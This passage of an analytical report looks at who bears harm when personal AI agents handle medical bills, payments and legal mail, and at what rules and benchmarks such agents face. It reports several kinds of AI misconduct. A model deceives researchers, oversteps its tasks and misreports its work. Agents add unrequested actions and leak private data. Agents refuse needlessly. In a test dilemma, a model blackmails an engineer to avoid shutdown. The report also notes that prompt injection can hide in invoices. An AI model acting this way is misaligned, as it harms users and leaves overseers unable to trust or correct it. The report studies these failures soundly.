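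The EU's AI Act applies to a broader group. Nannini and colleagues describe separate obligations for the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the system built on it and the deployer who uses that system. One company can hold more than one of these roles. Clara isn't a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The heaviest duties on system providers apply only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and sorting someone's mail may not count as one.

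Penalties also rarely compensate the people harmed. A company might pay a large fine for leaking diagnoses, and the patients would still have to sue to recover their own losses.

### Proposals for reform

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or meant. If AI programs have no intentions, a company could avoid those rules by replacing an employee with software. To prevent this, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) proposes judging AI by objective standards. Courts could treat a program as intending the foreseeable results of its acts, or could hold the people who build and use it to a standard of reasonable care. In Ruth's case, a court could ask whether a reasonable assistant with the same instructions would have accepted the $12,000, without having to decide whether her agent "meant" to accept it.

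It is hard to choose what courts should compare an agent's mistakes with. An agent might sort 10,000 letters more accurately than any person and then lose one that a child would have noticed. Courts that compare this mistake with what a careful human would do may condemn a system that is safer overall, while courts that compare it with what other agents would do may excuse a fault that all of those agents share. I think the human comparison is better for acts like settling a claim, where a company can make the agent ask first, and the comparison with other agents is better for rare reading errors.

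Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when someone delegates to an agent that knows more than they do, has discretion and may serve other interests. He concludes that society needs new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Roughly, agents should take account of people other than their users, outsiders should be able to see what agents do, and the law should allocate responsibility for harm. Agency law describes fairly well how a loyal agent would have handled Ruth's mail, but it is much less useful for deciding who pays, because a program has no money and most companies will deny that they agreed to be the agent.

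Strict liability would make someone pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues for applying it to the most advanced systems, mainly because they could cause disasters. For ordinary agents, its main advantage is that Ruth wouldn't have to investigate a model she can't inspect, and the company would have a reason to prevent every error that costs less to prevent than to compensate for.

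Blycha and colleagues leave open whether an agent's deployer should be strictly liable. They warn that the risk could discourage people from using agents at all unless there is a practical way to manage and insure it. This objection is serious if the deployer is Ruth, who would be liable for mistakes she couldn't prevent, but weaker if it is a large company that can test its agent and spread the cost across subscribers. Even then, somebody must decide what counts as an error. Ruth told her agent only to "keep up with her paperwork", so a company that had to pay for every bad result would also be paying for those caused by her vague instructions.

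They propose registering each AI system to one or more identified people or companies, and having organizations give access only to registered agents. A hospital could then find out who is responsible for an agent before giving it access. This would help most when several companies' agents work together or when a stranger's agent causes the harm.

The proposal would do little for Ruth, who already knows which company she pays every month but needs to know what that company owes her. Criminals and people running open-source agents at home would be the least likely to register. The proposal lists participants outside the framework among its limits.

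### Three harms and four possible bearers

The table covers the case where Ruth lives in the United States and chose the agent herself. "Settled" means established rules make the answer fairly clear in most places.

| Harm | User | Company offering the agent | Maker of the model | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends her diagnosis to her employer | Settled: she bears the harm unless she has a claim against someone else. | Open in the US. In the EU, it is settled that she could claim compensation for damage if the company broke the GDPR. | Open: a court would first have to find a duty of care. | Settled: the hospital isn't responsible for what an app she chose does with its copy. |
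| The agent wrongly accepts a settlement | Open: the acceptance may or may not bind her. | Open: the economic loss rule and the liability cap both favor the company. | Open: there may be no cap, but the economic loss rule is still an obstacle. | Settled that an insurer can lose the bargain if it had reason to know of a basic mistake. Open what should make it suspect an agent's error. |
| The agent misses the deadline for an insurance appeal | Settled: she loses the appeal unless the insurer or a court excuses the delay. | Open: she would have to show that it owed her a duty like a professional's. | Open: her claim is weaker still if another firm built the agent. | Settled: the insurer owes her nothing extra if it gave proper notice. |

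## What an agent should do, and why

Ruth would bear most of these losses herself or spend years trying to recover them, so she needs an agent that doesn't cause them. The laws on health records, payments and legal mail rarely mention AI agents, but it is fairly clear from them how a careful human helper would act in her accounts. Nine rules follow:

1. Stay within the mandate.
2. Don't pass as the user where the law asks for the user in person.
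3. Hand identity checks, signatures and sworn statements back to the user.
4. Read no more than the task needs.
5. Don't carry information from one setting into another.
6. Get fresh consent before an act that binds the user or can't be undone.
7. Respect other people who have rights in the account.
8. Keep a record the user can produce.
9. Stop when authority is in doubt.

All of them have costs, and some of them conflict.

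### How far the agent may go alone

The mandates payment companies use are signed records, but Ruth has so far given her agent only one sentence about medical bills and paperwork. Her bank will probably treat anything the agent does with her password as her own act, so a limit she sets in conversation protects her only if the agent follows it.

OpenAI (2025) described a better format in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The user and the agent first agree on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend, what data it may use and when it must pause. The system stores these limits in fields such as a maximum cost, and a timer ends the agent's authority unless the user renews it. For example, Ruth might let her agent pay three named clinics up to $200 a bill until the end of January.

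If the physiotherapist then raises her price to $210, Ruth would almost certainly want the agent to pay. Under the 2025 rule, the agent had to ask Ruth first, even if exceeding the limit seemed to be in her best interest. The rule is probably right, because an agent that guesses at her wishes over $10 could make the same kind of guess about a $6,000 surgery deposit. She may have to pay a late fee if the question arrives while she is on a plane, but she could avoid this by allowing for small price rises in the mandate.

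Ruth also has to decide how independent the agent should be. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels of authority: assisting, recommending, acting with approval and acting autonomously. Han is writing about financial institutions, where an agent might summarize a loan applicant's file or deny the loan. The model may be identical in both cases, but the institution needs much more evidence to justify the denial. The scale works for a personal agent too, provided the user sets the level for each kind of act and not for the agent as a whole:

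| | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient portal | Find an unpaid bill | Suggest an appointment time | Request a refill after the patient has answered the health questions | Download a new bill |
| Bank account | List last month's medical payments | Point out a possible double charge | Pay a new clinic | Pay a known clinic within the limit |
| Legal mail | Explain a letter | Suggest that the lawyer see an offer | Send a reply that the user has read | Put a deadline in the calendar |

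An act belongs in a column further to the left if the user can't reverse it or if someone else will rely on it as her own statement. Signing Helen's consent form for the heart procedure doesn't belong in any column.

### Steps that need a person

If an agent completes an identity check or a sworn statement in Ruth's place, it misleads the institution, and she may lose legal protection. The agent should fill in everything else, tell Ruth in plain words what she is about to approve, and let her complete the check or statement herself.

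This rule is awkward to apply on ordinary websites. Many have a box beside the words "I have read and agree to the terms", which most people tick without reading the terms. An agent that refused to tick it would be stricter than the person it works for. An agent can usually accept routine terms on Ruth's behalf, but it shouldn't state that she has read them when she hasn't. It should instead show her any unusual terms and let her tick the box. The agent clearly shouldn't tick a box that says "I am not a robot", because that would be untrue.

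If the agent drafts a message to the insurer and Ruth approves it, the message is hers and needs no label, just as a letter typed by a secretary needs none. If the agent sends a message she hasn't seen, it should identify itself as her AI agent, so that the insurer has less reason to treat a cheerful line about her health as her own admission. But some recipients will ignore a labeled message.

### What the agent reads and repeats

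An agent should open only the documents it needs for its task, because it can't leak one it has never opened. Any document it opens may pass through its developer's computers, where HIPAA usually doesn't apply, and could contain a prompt injection. An agent paying a bill, for example, should open the bill but not the clinical notes.

But suppose the bill includes a scan that Ruth doesn't remember having. The agent may need her medical record to check the charge. It can start with her list of appointments, which might show whether she had the scan, and ask her before opening the notes. The rule also means that an agent sent to pay a bill won't notice an abnormal blood result on the next page. A user who wants the agent to look for problems like that should tell it to.

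Deciding what the agent may repeat is harder. In 2004, Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a useful test called contextual integrity. Under this test, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave it, so information is not simply private or public. Five parameters describe any flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission, such as confidentiality between doctor and patient. A change in any one of them can turn a proper flow into a breach.

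Suppose Ruth's agent opens a $180 hospital bill and sees that it lists a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The hospital is the sender, Ruth is both the recipient and the subject, and the information is a diagnosis shared under medical confidentiality. This sharing is proper, and the agent needs to see the bill to pay it.

The bank's payment form has a space for a note. If the agent types "PTSD therapy" there, the same health information about the same person goes to a bank, under the terms of a payment record instead of medical confidentiality. An invoice number would identify the payment just as well without revealing the diagnosis.

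Other recipients may need different information. If Ruth claims the money back from a health spending account, its administrator may need a description of the treatment, and she accepted that when she joined. The agent can send what the administrator requires, which may be only the date and type of service. The other driver's insurer might also have a legitimate interest in the diagnosis if Ruth seeks compensation for the condition. But the insurer is her opponent, so she and her lawyer should decide when and how much to disclose.

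The theory is weak here because people haven't yet settled on norms for agents. It is debatable whether the company running Ruth's agent is a new recipient of her diagnosis or more like the maker of her filing cabinet. For a new kind of information flow, Nissenbaum would consider whether it serves the purposes of the setting, such as letting patients speak frankly to their doctors. Ruth can learn from this which reasons matter, but reasonable people could still disagree about the result.

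An agent can also carry information between settings by remembering it. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, most of which ChatGPT had initiated. The entries often included psychological or personal data. If Ruth's agent saves "user has PTSD" while paying a bill, the diagnosis could turn up months later in a letter to her employer. The agent should save the payee and the due date but not the diagnosis.

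Forgetting health information can also cause harm. When Ruth books a trip to see Clara, the travel insurance form may include a question about existing conditions, and leaving one out could invalidate her cover. The agent should tell her about the question, offer to check her medical record, and let her decide what to enter.

### Acts that bind, and other people's rights

When Ruth told her agent to keep up with her paperwork, the insurer hadn't yet offered her $12,000, so she can't have had that offer in mind. Fresh consent means she knows about the particular act, including what she would give up, and agrees to it.

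Waiting for Ruth's answer isn't always safe. Suppose she is in surgery and her 180 days to appeal her health insurer's refusal end tonight. Filing a one-line appeal would preserve her rights, and she could withdraw it tomorrow, but a missed deadline may be final. A human assistant would probably have implied authority to file the appeal, but an agent bound to a list of permitted acts would have that authority only if the list included it. Ruth should authorize a few protective steps in advance, such as filing a basic appeal or asking for more time.

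Asking too often is also risky. OpenAI warned in 2025 that people who must confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything. If Ruth approves 40 small requests in a day, she may approve the settlement out of habit. Her agent should ask only about important actions and combine the rest into a daily summary.

Ruth's consent doesn't cover everyone whose interests are at stake. Helen has rights over her own medical record but didn't choose the agent, and neither did the other owner of a joint account. Suppose Ruth shares a bank account with her estranged husband and tells the agent to move the whole balance into an account in her own name. Banks usually let either owner do this, although a court might later order her to return some of the money.

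The agent can't tell whether she is emptying the account out of spite or escaping from a violent man. It should point out the risk once and, if no court order or agreement forbids the transfer, do as she asks. It shouldn't alert her husband, because that could put her in danger. This leaves him less protected than the rule might suggest, but a stricter agent would be deciding a family dispute after hearing only one side.

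### Records and doubt

If Ruth disputes a payment, she will need to show what she told the agent and what it did. A useful record includes her instruction, the document the agent relied on, the time, any confirmation number and any approval she gave.

The agent has to make this record at the time, because asking it for an explanation later may not work. In Han's experiment on credit data, a routine model update changed one applicant's score by only 0.0092, which moved it across the approval threshold. An auditor with only the updated model couldn't reproduce the original denial, and the new model's explanation didn't account for it. Similarly, if an earlier model made a payment for Ruth in January, her agent could give a sensible but wrong reason for it in March.

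Han concludes that institutions should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the way its parts work together or the retained evidence changes materially. A consumer would quickly tire of renewing an agent's authority if the product changed every few weeks. It would be more reasonable to ask her again only about the broadest permissions, such as permission to pay new people.

Detailed records can be a risk. If an agent's log quotes a letter from the user's lawyer, it creates a second copy of that text, which an opponent might demand or a hacker might steal. The log should identify the letter by date and sender and leave out its contents.

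An agent may doubt its authority when a clinic's bank details change, when two instructions conflict, or when a web page contains instructions to do something Ruth never mentioned. Stopping is usually right, but it can be dangerous halfway through a task. If the agent cancels her old health insurance and then stops before buying the new policy, she is uninsured. The agent should check that it has authority for the whole sequence before it starts, and if doubt arises later, it should reach a safe point before stopping.

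### Should an agent refuse to break the law?

Suppose the insurer's lawyer has told Ruth to preserve evidence, and she asks her agent to delete a photograph that shows her carrying a kayak two weeks after the accident. The agent has to choose between following her instruction and obeying the law.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, argues that the agent should refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal that developers should design agents to reject illegal actions even when those actions serve the people they work for. The article draws on agency law, which developed on the assumption that human agents must obey the law themselves and answer for breaking it. This stops principals from profiting by having others do harm for them. If Ruth asked Tom to delete the photograph, he might refuse because a court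 could punish him. An AI agent doesn't fear punishment, so it would not have Tom's reason to refuse Ruth unless developers designed it to refuse.

One objection is that an agent should put loyalty to the user first. Ruth is an adult who can weigh the risk of a penalty, and her word processor lets her type a libelous letter. People also break minor rules all the time, and few would want an agent that won't pay a builder because the new fence is two inches too high. Users who expect their agents to judge them may also hide facts the agents need to help. These arguments are strong when the user bears the consequences, but much weaker for the photograph, because deleting it would cheat the other driver.

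Another objection is that a model may not know what the law requires. In some US states, one person on a phone call may record it without telling the others, while other states require everyone's consent. If Ruth asks her agent to record a call with the insurer's adjuster, whether that is legal may depend on which state the adjuster is in. Here the agent can avoid the problem by asking the adjuster for permission. Often, though, there is no such easy alternative, and a mistaken refusal would stop Ruth from doing something she has a right to do.

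Even perfect knowledge of the law wouldn't solve every problem. Besides the difficulty about intent that Ayres and Balkin address, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that acts harmless when humans do them may cause harm when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, one patient who checks for canceled appointments every hour hurts nobody, but if a million agents check every second, people without agents may never get those appointments.

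A model that interprets a vague instruction can choose an illegal way to carry it out, so its developers have to decide how it should treat the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that properly working machines "are not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law." His remark made sense for programs that followed rules a programmer had written, but a model that interprets instructions has more room to choose how it acts.

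A narrower duty than "obey every law" would meet most of the objections. The agent should refuse when the law is clear and the act would harm or deceive someone else, as deleting the photograph or inventing an answer on a prescription form would. When the law is unclear, or the risk falls mainly on Ruth, the agent should explain the risk and let her decide. It shouldn't report her to anyone, because it may have misunderstood the facts, and few people would trust an agent with their mail if it might report them. This duty won't prevent every wrong, since Ruth can still delete the photograph herself.

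### What caution costs

A cautious agent may do the most harm to the people who most need one. A man with a severe tremor may use an agent because he can't complete the bank's identity check on a phone, and a cautious agent may hand that step back to him. Helen's carers could face the same problem every day if the agent asked for her approval each time it opened a message.

Agents should leave the decision to the person but be flexible about how the person expresses it. If the bank accepts this, the man with the tremor could state his decision aloud, and the agent could press the button and keep the recording. The bank needs to offer a check he can use, because an agent that quietly completes one he can't leaves him unprotected if something goes wrong. Helen could approve routine tasks a month at a time and exclude her psychiatric notes.

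Telling people to ask their lawyer is little help if they don't have one. For them, even a cautious agent should explain a legal letter fully, calculate the deadline, describe the usual options and find free legal help nearby.

Small delays add up. Suppose Ruth answers 12 requests a week from her agent and each takes two minutes. She would spend about 21 hours a year supervising it. Developers may overlook the harm an overcautious agent does, because users complain about a wrong payment but usually not about an appeal the agent never helped them file.

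### What the developers have published

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists its core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Ruth's one-sentence mandate creates many such situations.

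The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Neither developers nor users can override a "root" rule, but users can change many lower-ranking defaults. As Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new version bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. The model also shouldn't treat its prediction of a user's decision as a decision the user has already made. So even if Ruth's agent is certain that she would take the $12,000, it has to wait for her answer.

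*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Spec expressly requires "contextual integrity". For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. The model also shouldn't use information merely because it is available, and it should distinguish what the user told it from what it inferred. Mowshowitz notes that the description of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private personal information. The 2025 version also barred the model from enforcing laws, for example by reporting its user.

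The rules on irreversible acts are weaker in one respect, because OpenAI has moved the general principle on controlling side effects from root to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. An agent can still follow Cornelißen's example and pay bills automatically but ask first if the payee's bank details have changed. Overriding the principle makes sense if Ruth wants old advertisements deleted without discussion, but it is riskier if she switches off every confirmation on the first day, before she knows what the agent might do.

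Anthropic relies more on character and judgment than on rules to guide its model, Claude. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes how a conscientious professional would behave: staying within the authorized scope, handling entrusted information responsibly, and following relevant laws and policies. It advises particular caution before destructive actions, since that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Claude should also weigh values such as privacy and the rule of law. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions concern extreme harms such as weapons capable of mass casualties, so Claude would have to use judgment about whether to disclose a diagnosis.

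OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also warns that Claude's behavior might not always match its ideals.

Neither document appears to cover whose consent counts when the user isn't the patient, which statements only the user may make, or what to do with legal advice meant for an opponent but sent to the user by mistake. The constitution leaves room for more detailed guidelines, but as Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, its section on them is brief and abstract, with examples such as where to draw the line on medical or legal advice. That example concerns what Claude tells people, but Ruth also needs to know what an agent will do in her accounts.

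Mowshowitz criticizes the new Spec for adding many examples that have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details has an obvious answer, since nearly any careful assistant would ask before paying. A second $180 bill from the same physiotherapist, with the usual bank details, would be a better test, because it could be a duplicate or a charge for another visit.

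Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance for developers on writing model specs and identified eight open problems. Hospitals, banks and bar associations could supply some of the missing examples for such cases, since they already know which mistakes human helpers make.

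## How well agents keep such rules now

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, give some idea of how often agents break rules like these. But nearly all benchmarks use invented people and simulated accounts, and the models tested are usually some months older than the ones people now use.

### Following a bank's procedures

Suppose a customer phones her bank to dispute a debit. If the bank wants written confirmation, Regulation E requires it to tell her so when she calls and to give her the address to send it to. An agent that files the dispute correctly but leaves out this notice gets the right result without following the required process.

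*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for failures like this with 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and health care. An AI model plays the customer, and the agent being tested works on simulated records. Software checks the order of the agent's steps and whether it had permission for them, and a second AI model judges what the agent said.

Seven models made 840 attempts in total. They reached the right outcome in 69% of attempts, but did so while following the required process in only 14%. In banking, the figures were 94% and 6%, so a bank that checked only outcomes would think the problem was almost solved. The best model, GLM-5.1, met both requirements in 22% of its attempts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 21%.

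These failures don't prove that anyone broke the law, because some of the requirements are ordinary business procedures. Only the AI judge assessed most of the failures. An expert who reviewed 120 conversations agreed with about 95% of the failures the judge had flagged, although the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the judge.

The agent in this test works for the bank, unlike Ruth's agent, which doesn't have to give anyone a Regulation E notice. But Ruth's agent must also take steps that aren't needed to finish the task, such as asking her before it pays a new clinic, and the models in this test didn't reliably take steps of that kind.

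The best-known tests of this kind are the τ-bench family, from the AI company Sierra. Each test gives the agent a written policy, tools and a simulated customer. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the second version, τ²-bench, mixes requests the agent must refuse with requests it must carry out, so an agent can't do well by always agreeing or always refusing. Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

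*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) adds a harder setting, an invented bank whose rules are scattered over 698 documents. An average task requires about 19 of them. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the requests in the order she made them fails.

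When the benchmark launched, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 26% of these tasks. Sierra later reported 37% for GPT-5.5, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a live results page, now lists Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51%. The best score has roughly doubled since March, though the testers' setups may differ, and any figure in this section could go out of date as quickly.

### Reading and sharing too much

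An agent can complete a task correctly and still share sensitive information with the wrong person. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 986 task sequences, each with about six tasks involving one user's mail, calendar and notes. New messages arrive between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of people who may know it, and no task requires sharing it with anyone else. Nothing is marked "confidential", so the agent has to work out what is sensitive from the situation.

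Six models avoided leaks in 68% to 90% of individual tasks, but avoided them throughout a whole sequence of tasks only 13% to 53% of the time. In a smaller pilot with the open-source agent OpenClaw, 67 of the 87 leaks happened in steps where the agent did what the user had asked. For example, it scheduled a meeting to dismiss an employee and revealed to that employee that the company had been secretly investigating them. A manager who checked only that the meeting was in the calendar would have missed the leak.

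Goel and Gurevych (2026) found even higher rates in *Capable but Careless*, where 15 agents leaked in 68% of scenarios on average. But the researchers used an automated search to find everyday requests that had led other models to leak, so the results are better for comparing agents than for estimating how often they leak in normal use.

One user asked for a quick message telling Nora what was left on a to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7, the most careful of the 15 agents, sent all 12 items, including the plumber and the vet. Ruth's agent could make the same mistake if her employer asked how her recovery was going.

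Agents also read more data than they need. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PrivacyPeek* with 1,182 cases from 16 fields, including health care, finance and legal services. In one example, a task needs a single vital sign, and the agent can request either that field or the patient's whole record, which includes the home address and national ID number.

Ten agents read sensitive information they didn't need in 7% to 52% of cases, depending on the agent. Those that completed more tasks generally did this more often, though GPT-5.1 was a partial exception, completing 86% of tasks and reading too much in 21%. The newest models tested date from 2025.

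A website can also learn about a user from an agent's clicks. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents shopping on Amazon and eBay after giving them facts about the user, some of them irrelevant to the task. An agent buying glucose test strips for a recently divorced woman might type "divorced" into the search box or click on a product labeled for divorce parties. The agents revealed irrelevant facts through clicks and scrolling about five times as often as through typing.

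The study tested older models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o) on shopping tasks, so its results may not apply to hospital portals. When the researchers removed the irrelevant facts beforehand, the agents' success rate rose by up to 17.9%. Giving an agent fewer irrelevant facts may therefore make it better at its task as well as safer.

Two earlier benchmarks established this line of work, and their scores are now mostly of historical interest. PrivacyLens, from 2024, gave the agent all the information at the start and scored one final action. AgentDAM, from 2025, tested whether web agents avoided using unneeded personal data in single tasks. Staab and colleagues argue that such short tests miss how an assistant accumulates information across tasks.

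### Knowing a rule and acting on it

Some tests measure only a model's judgment. According to *MPCI-Bench* (2026), PrivaCI-Bench (2025) tests whether models can tell which flows of information comply with laws such as HIPAA and the GDPR. A model that can't answer such questions probably shouldn't handle medical records. But HIPAA usually doesn't bind Ruth's agent, so typing "PTSD therapy" in a payment note might be lawful under HIPAA and still be a serious mistake.

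A model's good answer to a privacy question is also weak evidence that it will behave well. Zhang and colleagues cite the PrivacyLens research for the finding that what models say about privacy poorly predicts what they do when carrying out a task. One likely reason is that asking a model whether Nora should see the vet appointment makes it consider Nora, while an agent writing the message has to think of that question itself. In the run described above, the agent's first recorded reasoning was about which items were still unchecked.

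Goel and Gurevych tested a remedy, and the results support this explanation. They told three models to start by naming the recipient and what would be appropriate for that person to see. Among the tasks the models attempted, leaks fell from 52% to 16%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 63% to 86%. The researchers hadn't retrained the models, which must therefore already have had most of the knowledge they needed.

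More general reminders helped much less. Staab and colleagues found that a basic privacy instruction changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but I suspect that "respect privacy" fails because the agent still has to notice when privacy is at stake.

Agents can also misapply the right rule when they have it. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the bank documents each task required, the best model still passed only 40% of the tasks. In one task, the bank's system shows that a dispute is under review, and the customer then claims that the bank has approved all her disputes. Many agents credited the money without checking.

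Researchers can detect either problem only by watching the agent work, preferably on the same cases they have quizzed it about. *MPCI-Bench* lists *Privacy in Action* (2025) as a study of the gap between agents' answers and their actions in realistic workflows.

### Fifty steps in a row

Even a small failure rate matters to someone who uses an agent every day. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent keeps the rules in 98% of steps and that each step is independent. Its chance of completing 50 steps without a breach is 0.98^50, or about 36%. To have a 90% chance, it would need to keep the rules in about 99.8% of steps.

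The results from Staab and colleagues fit this arithmetic well. The best rate they measured for avoiding leaks was 89.5% of tasks. At that rate, an agent should get through six tasks without a leak about 51% of the time, and the best rate they measured for whole sequences was 53%.

Steps aren't always independent, though. The τ-bench tests measure how often an agent passes the same task on all four tries. Sierra gives GPT-5.5's rate as 20.6%, compared with 37.4% for a single try. If the tries were independent, the four-try rate would be only about 2%. The model must therefore pass some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time.

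If Ruth's agent has paid the physiotherapist correctly for six months, it will probably do so next month, but that record is much weaker evidence of how it will handle its first letter from a new insurer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability, partly because its explicit rules make breaches easy to identify. Compliance with Ruth's one-sentence instruction would be much harder to score.

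### Staying within the task

Sierra describes a common failure in which the agent does everything the customer wanted, then adds something "helpful" without permission. It might order the replacement card the customer asked for and also file a fraud dispute. Claude Opus 4.7 does this less than the previous version. ST-WebAgentBench, another benchmark, tests for related failures by measuring whether agents follow policies while working on websites.

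Recent evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 and expected to be much better at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

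In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorized scope and the other on reporting what it had done. This combination is especially bad for someone in Ruth's position, because she relies on the agent's report to find out that it has overstepped.

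The episode shows that a newer and more capable model can be worse at keeping within its authority. But because OpenAI found these faults in its own tests before release, they don't show how often agents overstep in customers' accounts. OpenAI deserves credit for testing for such faults and acting on the result.

Prompt injection needs separate tests because the privacy tests above involve no attacker. An agent that never overshares by accident might still obey a hidden instruction in an invoice. Mao and colleagues complain that security researchers often treat finance as just another use of language models and overlook that some transactions are irreversible. Average success rates are also less reassuring against a deliberate attacker, because if an agent resists 99 malicious emails out of 100, a criminal can send more.

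### How to count a refusal

An agent that refuses every task never leaks anything, so a benchmark that counts only leaks rewards useless agents. The results of Goel and Gurevych show how misleading this can be:

| Agent | Completed the task | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 19% | 42% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 46% | 15% | 55% |
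| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 leaked at similar rates, but GPT-5.4 refused 42% of the scenarios and leaked in about a third of the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost everything users asked and leaked almost every time.

The researchers also tried having a separate model remove sensitive details from each draft before the agent sent it. Leaks fell from 38% to 10%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 63% to 23%, because the filter removed details without accounting for which ones the recipient needed, such as the invoice number on a hospital bill.

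A benchmark for personal agents should therefore report breaches and needless refusals separately, and weight each refusal by what the user loses. Ruth can download a bill herself in a minute if the agent refuses, but she may lose $6,000 if it won't help with an insurance appeal on the last day, so the test should count that refusal as a serious failure.

The test shouldn't count it as a refusal when the agent hands an identity check or a signature back to the user, but it should record how often the agent asks her for help. Staab and colleagues found that letting their system consult the user could increase how many tasks it completed properly, but the user then had more decisions to make.

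### What these tests leave out

None of the tests reported here puts a user's agent in a real patient portal or bank account. *SPILLage* used live websites, but only shopping sites. In the health care tasks in *CXBench*, the agent acts for the institution, not the user. The tests also don't cover the legal problems in Ruth's inbox, such as an offer with an expiry date or an opponent's privileged letter that arrives by mistake.

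These tests also don't cover the limits on what a proxy may do. Shi and colleagues' invented bank has rules about what joint account holders may do, but the agent applying them works for the bank. None of the tests includes a case like Helen's, in which her daughter has her password and an agent finds a psychiatrist's note while looking for a bill.

Pressure from the user is another gap. Ruth might tell her agent to tick "no side effects" on Helen's refill form because the pharmacy closes in ten minutes. *PolicyGuide* mentions a 2025 project called CRAFT that supplies adversarial users, so researchers have begun to study people who push back. But a company's agent is supposed to resist a customer who wants to get around the rules, while Ruth's agent is supposed to be on her side, which probably makes it harder to refuse her.

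A hospital could test all this without risking anyone's privacy by using a copy of its portal filled with invented patients. The tester would log the agent in through a daughter's proxy account, ask it to pay a bill and request a refill, and then tell it to hurry. Afterwards, the hospital could check which pages the agent opened, what it entered on the form and whether it told the daughter about the note.

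## Training signals that could teach these rules

A training signal is any example, preference, rule or reward from which a model learns how to behave. A developer could use a hospital's invented patients to train an agent as well as to test it. Goel and Gurevych's results suggest that models already have much of the knowledge they need, so training has to get them to use it without a reminder, late in a long, boring task.

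### Documents that explain the rules

Models first learn by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. A developer can add documents about how the model should behave, such as invented articles on why an assistant leaves a diagnosis out of a payment note. At this stage the model only learns to predict the text and isn't rewarded for good conduct.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Gains from such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training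 makes its high-scoring attempts more likely.

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they are first trained on documents about different specifications. One agent might learn from examples of asking before paying a new clinic that new clinics are suspicious, while another might learn from the same examples that Ruth should make any decision she hasn't already made. Only the second lesson would help an agent handle a settlement offer.

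A model could learn to recite a rule without following it. Encouragingly, Kutasov's team found that models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

### Worked demonstrations

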